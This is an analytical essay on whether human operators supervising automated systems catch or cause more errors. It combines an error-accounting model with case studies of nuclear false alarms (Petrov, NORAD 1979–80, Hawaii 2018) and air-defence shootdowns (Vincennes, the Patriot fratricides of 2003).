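# Whether human operators more often caught or caused errors in high-consequence automation

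## What counts as catching or causing an error

In September 1983 a Soviet officer on watch at a missile-warning centre correctly judged that a computer's report of an American attack was false. In July 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* misread a combat system that was correctly tracking an airliner, and shot the airliner down. In both cases a person was supervising an automated system in a setting where one mistake could kill many people. The same arrangement exists in airliners, nuclear plants, hospital drug systems and self-driving cars, and increasingly in work that people hand to AI models.

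A pair of cases like this shows that operators can both prevent and cause disasters, but it can't show which they do more often. Nobody knows how many times in those years a crew agreed with a correct machine or quietly corrected a faulty one. The public is also more likely to hear about a shootdown, which leaves wreckage and leads to an inquiry, than about a dismissed false alarm, which may leave only a line in a log. Collecting more cases doesn't help much, because the same bias affects which ones are reported.

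An *operator* is a person who supervises or uses an automated system while it runs, such as a pilot, a member of a missile crew, a nurse, or the safety driver in a test car. Designers and managers are not operators, even when they shape what operators do. A system with a *human in the loop* cannot act until a person approves, while one with a *human on the loop* acts by itself, but a person can intervene.

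Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, that can run with a human either in the loop or on the loop. Both track aircraft and missiles and help to tell friend from enemy, partly through identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder tells a military system that it is friendly. With a human in the loop, the system picks out the threats but a person has to fire. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself at whatever meets set parameters and a person can only halt the engagement, so the missile is launched if the operator does nothing.

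### The outcomes

An automated system's output is right or wrong, and the operator goes along with it or acts against it.

| | Operator goes along | Operator acts against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation right** | Correct acceptance | Wrong override |
| **Automation wrong** | Accepted error | Catch |

Silence counts as an output. An operator who does nothing because an alarm failed to sound has accepted an error, just like one who follows a bad instruction. Some researchers use other terms for the two bad outcomes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* uses "misuse" for accepting incorrect advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice.

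*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's job as signal detection, which means telling a real signal from noise. The signal is an automation error, so catching one is a hit and overriding a correct output is a false alarm. An operator who becomes more suspicious without better information will catch more errors but also override more correct outputs.

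The table does not cover a *failed takeover*, in which the automation stops working or hands over control and the operator then mishandles the situation. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. After the autopilot shut off, the crew had no autopilot decision to accept or reject. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also separate handover from error detection, and observe that handover depends on the person knowing enough about the current situation to take control safely.

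### What "caused" means

One event can contain several outcomes. Suppose dispensing software proposes ten times the right dose, a pharmacist approves it, and the bedside nurse stops it. The event includes one accepted error and one catch, but a hospital that records only harmful events will count neither.

The designers' share of the blame is harder to settle. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots had not responded to the unintended action of a new flight-control program as Boeing had assumed they would when it rated the hazard. Boeing's rating had in effect relied on pilots to catch the problem. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher quoted in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, complains that engineers build systems in which people are bound to make mistakes, then blame the operator instead of the design. Data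 that might help divide the blame are scarce. Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, because some types of error are reported more readily than others and people may disagree about where an error came from.

Any count of errors that operators "caused" needs a stated standard. Under a strict, counterfactual standard, the operator caused a harm if the same automation would have avoided it had the operator not acted or not been there. This includes a wrong override that ends in harm, but not an accepted error if the system would have gone ahead anyway, because the operator only failed to stop a harm that was already coming. A looser standard counts every harm that a competent operator could have prevented, including accepted errors and many failed takeovers. The strict standard suits decisions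 about whether to have an operator at all, and the looser one suits assessments of how well operators do the job. Under either standard, the designer can also be a cause.

The strict standard is hard to apply when a system needs human approval to act. If a crew approves a shot at a friendly aircraft, removing the crew would have saved the aircraft, because the launcher cannot fire without approval. But no army would field a launcher that never fires. The realistic alternative is the same system in automatic mode, which would also have fired. Whether the crew "caused" the loss depends on which alternative is used for comparison, and reasonable people choose differently.

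### When a human check helps

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can also introduce errors of their own.

Let *p* be the chance that the automation errs, *d* the share of its errors that the operator catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. With no operator, the error rate is *p*. With one, the missed errors remain, at a rate of *p*(1 − *d*), and the wrong overrides come on top, at a rate of (1 − *p*)*f*. The new error rate is

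*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

which is lower than *p* only if

*pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*.

The left side is the errors prevented and the right side the errors added. They balance when *p* = *f*/(*d* + *f*).

Take an operator who catches half of the automation's errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly overrides one correct output in a thousand (*f* = 0.001). Over 100,000 outputs:

| Automation's error rate, *p* | Errors with no operator | Prevented | Added | Errors with operator |
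|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 500 | 99 | 599 |
| 0.002 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.0005 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 125 |

When the automation errs once in a hundred times, the operator prevents about five errors for each one added. When it errs once in two thousand times, the same operator adds about four errors for each one prevented, and total errors more than double, because there are fewer errors to catch but about as many correct outputs to spoil. Better detection has a limited effect. Even an operator who caught every error would only break even when the automation errs about once in a thousand times (*p* = 0.001).

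Real values of *f* can be much larger. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong nearly one time in five before acting on every objection reduced the total number of errors. The 10% figure is probably high for a cockpit, because rating a lesson leaves more room for honest disagreement than reading an altimeter does, but it shows how far the break-even point can move.

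The accounting works for any checker, human or not. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, applied it to AI models answering 150 competition-mathematics questions. Each model's starting answer was its most frequent one in 16 attempts. A second method could override that answer if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. When the second method was to write and run programs, and five of the eight attempts had to agree, overrides corrected 2.81 wrong answers per hundred cases and spoiled 0.67 right ones. Requiring six to agree lowered those figures to 2.59 and zero. The net gains were similar, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would have hidden the errors introduced under the five-attempt rule.

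Ma and Zhang also count overrides that replace one wrong answer with another. The equivalent for an operator is to correctly distrust a faulty instrument but then take the wrong action. This does not count as catching an error, so *d* should exclude it.

Errors in high-consequence work are almost never equally bad, but the analysis so far treats them as if they were. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine based on the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, the miss and false-alarm rates of each, and the prior probability of a failure. We can similarly account for costs here by multiplying each side of the inequality by its own cost: *L* for letting an automation error through and *W* for a wrong override. The check is then worthwhile if *pdL* > (1 − *p*)*fW*.

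A pilot who breaks off a good automatic landing wastes fuel and a few minutes, while one who lets a bad landing continue may lose the aircraft. If *L* is a hundred times *W*, the operator in the table is worth having even at *p* = 0.0005, and the break-even point drops to about one error in 50,000. The costs are reversed when the override means firing on an aircraft that the system has correctly identified as civilian. The automation would then have to be wrong about one time in six before this operator did more good than harm.

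### Why the catch rate may fall as machines improve

The example holds *d* fixed while *p* falls. Bainbridge's paper is the classic explanation of why this overestimates the operator. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial process plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them to watch the system and take over when it fails, but automation makes people worse at both tasks.

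Operators take over from automation less well when their skills have faded from lack of use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect and set the process swinging around its target. Such an operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act quickly after a failure has no time to do this. Yet taking over usually requires more skill than ordinary running, because something unusual has gone wrong.

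Monitoring automation is also hard. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staging extra computer failures to keep operators alert doesn't solve it either, because they will stop trusting the computer.

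Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the job, the human who must decide which of its decisions to accept has "an impossible task". That seems too strong as a general rule, because an operator may have evidence that the computer lacks, such as a second instrument or a view out of the window, and can then catch errors without being better at calculating. The objection is hard to answer when the operator has only the computer's information. The paper reports no new measurements and bases its argument on earlier findings taken together. Bainbridge recommends more practice and suggests that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training.

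Researchers have separate names for the ways *d* can fall. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection of rare signals over time on watch. *Complacency* is checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right, which can happen even at the start of a watch. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow the system's output despite contrary evidence, even when the operator is alert and looking at that evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, found complacency in both experts and novices when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias appeared in both teams and individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. These findings are hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's remedy, at least for the monitoring half of the job.

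Even a worker with none of these failings might check less as the machine improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person who checks AI drafts and weighs the time spent checking against the harm of a missed error. More checking time raises the chance of finding an error, but each extra minute adds less. As the AI improves, the best policy is to reduce checking just enough to keep the rate of missed errors constant, and to stop once checking is no longer worth the time. In the paper's worked example, that constant rate is about 0.85% of drafts. The share of errors caught, *d*, is therefore about 92% when the AI errs in 10% of its drafts, 58% when it errs in 2%, and zero when it errs in less than 0.85%. Someone who overestimates the AI checks even less and misses more errors. The model leaves out wrong overrides, so in it checking can waste time but never add an error.

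In practice *f* might fall too, since people who trust a system have less reason to overrule it. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarising research on diagnostic aids, reports that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. If *d* drops with *p* while *f* changes little, the check stops helping at a higher error rate than the table's fixed numbers suggest.

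### What the evidence can measure

Case histories from missile warning, air defence, airliners and military AI show how each outcome happens. They don't provide values for *p*, *d* or *f*, though a well-documented case may support a good guess at the counterfactual. Accident files record accepted errors, wrong overrides and failed takeovers that ended in harm, but omit most catches. Observers on ordinary flights can also count catches, so their data come closer to measuring *d*.

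In laboratory experiments, including those in which people check AI output, researchers plant the faults themselves. This lets them set *p* and measure *d* and *f* directly, but usually at failure rates far above what an airline or a reactor operator would tolerate. Risk studies of nuclear plants use a *human error probability*, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task. When the task is to catch a fault, this is an estimate of 1 − *d*. In hospitals, researchers can compare the software's advice and the clinician's action with an expert reviewer's judgment of what was right. If the reviewer is reliable, they can estimate *d* and *f* at the error rates of real work. Self-driving test cars log when the safety driver takes over. Engineers can then simulate what the car would have done without the takeover, which is about as close as anyone gets to observing the counterfactual.

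## False warnings of nuclear attack

In September 1983, the officer on watch at a command centre outside Moscow was Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel. The centre ran Oko ("the Eye"), a new satellite system that watched American missile fields for launches. A computer decided whether a signal was a launch, and the system's designers were proud of automating that decision. Petrov's job was to evaluate the data and report to his superiors.

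### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Nearly everything the public knows about that night comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later, the best known to David Hoffman of *The Washington Post*. In the version that Daily Kos reproduces in *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), the computer registered a missile launch from a base in the United States, and the word "Start" flashed on Petrov's panel. Petrov remembered being in shock for 15 seconds. The computer then reported four more launches. According to an interview in the *Sun Journal*, some 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked towards Petrov, who shouted into an intercom for them to get back to work.

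Petrov decided in under five minutes that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, this was mainly because he expected an American first strike to be a barrage meant to cripple the Soviet Union, not five missiles. He also doubted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it might seem. Ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, minutes after launch, so the radars would probably have shown nothing yet even in a real attack. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* reports that more than 30 computer checks confirmed the launches, but those checks probably all used the same satellite data. If so, they could show that the computer had processed the signal properly, but not that the signal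 came from a missile. Petrov therefore had little independent evidence either way and relied mostly on his idea of how a war would start, which could have been wrong, since Soviet planners did worry about a strike aimed only at the country's leaders.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. In Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. In an account on armscontrol.ru he took no action, and in the Sun Journal interview he telephoned his superiors to report a false alarm. The Sun Journal version fits best with Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, in which the alert had already gone to the general staff automatically and Petrov could only add his judgement that it was wrong. The interviews also disagree on small details (Petrov "was not sweating" in one and was "drenched in sweat" in another), and a semi-official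 Russian history puts the episode in July. These discrepancies are no reason to doubt that Petrov judged the alert false, but the minute-by-minute story rests on his memory alone.

Sunlight caused the false alarm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites viewed the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and natural phenomena would seldom resemble one. Near the autumn equinox, the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up, and sunlight glinting off high clouds looked like rocket flames. Russia Matters, drawing on Hoffman's later book, identifies the satellite as Cosmos 1382. Petrov believed the investigators had wanted a scapegoat for equipment that the military had rushed into service.

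### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Petrov clearly caught an error. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* makes the much bigger claim that his decision "may have saved the world". Whether it did depends on what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack.

Specialists disagree about whether Stanislav Petrov's call averted a war. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that if Soviet leaders were told an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide, they "would make a decision to retaliate" (quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Stanislav Petrov*). Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, thinks Petrov deserves the praise but doubts that his call averted a war. At least three more command centres had to assess the warning, including those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of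 them would have recognised the alarm as false.

Podvig also argues that a warning alone would not have led the Soviet Union to launch its missiles. He says it planned to absorb a strike and retaliate with what survived, whereas the popular story assumes that, like the United States, it was ready to launch as soon as it detected an attack. On his account, a warning could at most have led the leadership to issue a preliminary command that made the forces able to retaliate. Retaliation would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was moving towards launching while under attack, but Podvig says that plan also required detonations first.

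Podvig's case is the more detailed of the two, and it makes a launch that night look unlikely. It is strongest on procedure, but what frightened leaders would have done is harder to know, and the account on armscontrol.ru calls the launch arrangements then in place "unclear". The three further layers may also have offered less protection than their number suggests. If, for illustration, each layer would have independently passed a false alarm one time in ten, all three would have done so one time in a thousand. But the officers above Petrov had to rely partly on what he told them. If a confirmation from the satellite centre had inclined people at all three layers to believe the alarm, the chance of all three failing would have been closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand. Podvig also says that nobody knows what would have followed a confirmation.

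### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American officers had better means of checking. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators, describe a system in which satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor and radars then tracked the missile. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) processed the data and sent warnings to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one set of radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, so an officer could compare NORAD's warning with the sensor data.

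When something looked odd, the posts conferred by telephone. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 147 "missile display conferences" about possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. Hart and Goldwater count four such conferences in 1979 and 1980. The final step, a "missile attack conference" with the president, had never happened.

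On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no missiles. The officers judged the warning false in under six minutes.

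Brown told Carter that no one had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. But *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs to prepare for a launch. Both accounts may be true if the crews reacted to the warning without waiting for an order.

People had also helped to create this alarm. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the story. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on the alarms, calls that story a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander could not say whether the cause was human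 error, computer error or both. But people had chosen to run tests on a live warning system. NORAD had recommended buying a separate test computer, but the request was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on one, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The officers on duty caught the error, and the testers and budget officials shared responsibility for it.

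The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m., when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty controller had meanwhile sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones. Within minutes every post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and the posts' displays differed. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, mentions sudden counts such as 200 and 2,000.

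A faulty 46-cent chip produced those numbers. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check its lines, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers saw nothing wrong while SAC's screens showed an attack.

SAC acted on the false data but then caught the error. Its duty officer followed instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack, but the crews never took off. After the incident, new instructions required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the force. The Pacific Command's airborne command post did take off, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because its launch was part of the routine for a threat assessment conference.

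Three days later, NORAD caused a second alarm while looking for the source of the first. Its staff ran the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that further tests could not make the suspect chip fail.

Some less famous alarms ended similarly. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) informed the national security adviser in June 1978 that a computer error at one radar had led to a seven-minute conference. That radar came near the end of the warning sequence, so a real attack should have shown up elsewhere first. In October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a missile would land off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) noted that the duty officer should technically have called in the defence secretary immediately, but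 the command centre considered this and held off. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

### An alarm that a person sent

In Hawaii in January 2018, human error rather than a machine fault caused a false missile alert. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill at a change of shift. The recorded message contained the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill". One employee believed the attack was real, chose the live alert, and clicked to confirm at the software's prompt. People across the state received phone alerts telling them to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile.

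Military sensors had correctly shown nothing, so this was close to a wrong override, although the employee was reacting to a recording, not a sensor. The confirmation step didn't help because the same person made the mistake and confirmed it. Staff learned from the military within a few minutes that there had been no launch, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. The agency had no message ready for a false alarm.

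### Luck or layered checks

Official judgements of the 1980 alarms differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" come close to nuclear war, because the human part of the system had correctly evaluated the electronic part's errors. GAO wrote that false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

Scholars disagree similarly about the whole Cold War record. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, studied the American alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and treated them as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in complex systems. In the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, and that they were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, which officials avoided confronting by blaming a cheap chip or a careless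 individual. Chatham House, a London research institute, also thinks the world has been lucky, and credits individuals who often disobeyed protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and reached nearly the opposite view. Tertrais found that the people in charge were, with rare exceptions, prudent, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

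Both sides mostly accept the same facts but disagree about how many more things had to go wrong, and how likely those things were to go wrong together. Tertrais's view seems right for the American alarms as they happened. Several posts had separate evidence and used it within minutes, mostly following procedure. But the coincidence that worried Sagan was plausible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four real missiles in a submarine exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that morning, the sensors would have shown real launches too. The officers' scepticism also depended partly on relations being calm enough in November 1979 that a surprise attack seemed implausible. In a crisis, the same officers might have found an attack easier to believe.

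Each time operators caught a false warning, waiting a few minutes was fairly safe. Petrov's superiors did not have to launch before the first explosion, and SAC could start its engines and then shut them down. Land-based missiles took about 30 minutes to arrive, but submarine-launched ones could arrive much sooner. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom wondered during the Oregon alarm how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Even precautions carried some risk. Reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, and a defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good. The American catches also depended on evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Petrov had much less of that evidence, so his judgement was more impressive, but it is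 a less reassuring model for handling other false warnings.

### Why there is no catch rate

Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and GAO adds a fifth for 6 June. None of the five involved an attack, and nobody launched anything in response. Five cases are too few to show that crews reliably catch false warnings. Even if each warning had a 45% chance of getting past every check, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all five. The 147 display conferences seem more informative, and by the same test they rule out a failure rate much above 2%. But at roughly a hundred such conferences a year, a 2% failure rate would mean two disasters annually. Many of those conferences were also probably easy cases, so they are weak evidence about the hard ones.

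The count of harmless false alarms is incomplete because NORAD kept no records before June 1980 of false data from its computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen thought such data occurred two or three times a year. A false alarm that crews failed to catch might have started a war that left no one to record it. Anyone able to study the record will therefore find no such failure in it, whether crews catch 90% of serious false warnings or all but one in a million.

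There is also no evidence on whether crews would make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack, because no crew has ever had to recognise one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether controllers who dealt so well with bad data could have handled a real attack that began with bad data.

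## Air-defence crews that fired on the wrong aircraft

The officers who dismissed false missile warnings could usually wait a few minutes before deciding. An air-defence crew often has less time, and may lose the ship or the battery if it waits. American crews fired on an airliner in 1988 and on friendly jets in 2003 and 2024. Investigators later compared what the equipment had shown with what the crews believed.

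### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with about 290 people on board. Bandar Abbas is also a military airfield, and Iran had moved F-14 fighters there the week before. American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. The ship's missiles destroyed it seven minutes after take-off.

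Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). According to the ship's data tapes, its Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly. The airliner climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, reaching about 385 knots, stayed inside its civil airway, and answered IFF only in Mode III, which airliners use. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in an endorsement to the inquiry that Aegis left the identification of aircraft types to people, so Kahn and colleagues overstate its role when they write that it identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft.

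The crew mistakenly concluded that an F-14 was diving at them. The mistake began soon after the airliner took off, when an operator sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) query from a separate device aimed at the Bandar Abbas area. The device did not follow a target unless the operator moved it by hand, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The reply came in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen, where it stayed even though the main system never registered a Mode II reply from the airliner.

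In the last half-minute before the captain fired, the sailor who relayed track information called out that the aircraft was losing altitude. Others later testified to figures that fit a descent:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude a crew member remembered | Altitude on the tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 12,000 feet | 8,400 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 10,300 feet | 9,200 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
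| At firing | 6,000 to 8,000 feet | about 12,400 feet |

Taken together, several crew members' memories describe a smooth descent that never happened, although some of their colleagues remembered the altitude correctly. In its own radio warnings, the crew had given the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

Two or three minutes before the shot, one officer saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. About 18 miles away, sailors on the frigate USS *Sides* also saw the aircraft climbing, and two of them took it for a civil flight. They said they had told their ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would pass far enough from his ship and an F-14 could do little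 to a ship, so he could be right about the danger without knowing it was an airliner. His ship was also not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for it.

The testimony differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. The inquiry's explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of an attack rejects data that don't fit. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, accepted this explanation and thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". He noted that the officer who passed the report to Rogers had not looked at the console in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing.

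Crowe thought the reported altitude probably didn't determine Rogers's decision, because an unidentified aircraft was closing, ignoring warnings, and leaving him less than five minutes to decide. The same signs had been reliable in April, when another American ship fired on an Iranian fighter that ignored warnings and kept coming. Still, Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, which suggests a correct altitude report could also have affected his decision.

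*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) favours explanations that rely less on psychology. Aegis consoles gave altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of this in the 1970s. Someone may have mistaken the falling range for a falling altitude.

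The crew may also have looked up the wrong aircraft. The *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474. The system then automatically changed the number to 4131, which the *Sides* was using, and 4474 passed to an American naval aircraft over 100 miles away. The inquiry's timeline partly supports this explanation. Two men remembered the target at 7,800 feet and about 450 knots, much faster than the airliner, and the tapes show the naval aircraft at 448 knots. But the system dropped the naval aircraft's track before Rogers fired, and the airliner's own track reached 7,800 feet again after the missiles struck, so the men may have been remembering its altitude as it fell.

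Firing on the airliner was a wrong override, since the readings were right and the crew misread them. As far as the published settings show, it also meets the strict standard for causing harm, because a sailor, not the automatic rule, labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy". The sailor was following standing orders for flights out of Iran. The automatic rule for labelling aircraft as enemies that day applied only at speeds of 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

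Without the tapes, the official history might have recorded the shootdown as justified. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour, and outside its air corridor. All three statements were wrong. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, but it planned to change the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

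### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery.

The British board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several reasons for the false label. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them. The jet's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the battery got no answer to its encrypted query. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

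The crew believed the screen and had about a minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Nobody outside the battery was well placed to object, because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States and it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms.

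The crew accepted an error without breaking a rule. Patriot in automatic mode would presumably have fired too, so by that comparison the crew did not cause the loss.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened when commanders then tried to add a human check. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Under the new procedure, batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire, and one launcher fired a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18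 and killed its pilot.

This was another accepted error, though the director did not realise that preparing to fire was the last human decision. Hawley does not mention anyone questioning the track before the launch. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

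Unusually, the total number of engagements is known, so an error rate can be calculated. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight successful and one probably successful. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives 11 engagements, 18% of them against friendly aircraft. Ding counts three errors in 12 by including an American F-16 that a Patriot radar had locked on to, but in that incident the F-16 fired, not the Patriot.

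Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. This rate is far lower than 18%, but both figures are correct because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a very rare mistake about a friendly aircraft produces a large share of wrong shots. Neither figure measures how often Patriot mislabelled a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. This probably happened sometimes, since Ding reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.

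The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. It also found that Patriot batteries got too little information from other units. The system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft, and the panel wanted operators to have more control.

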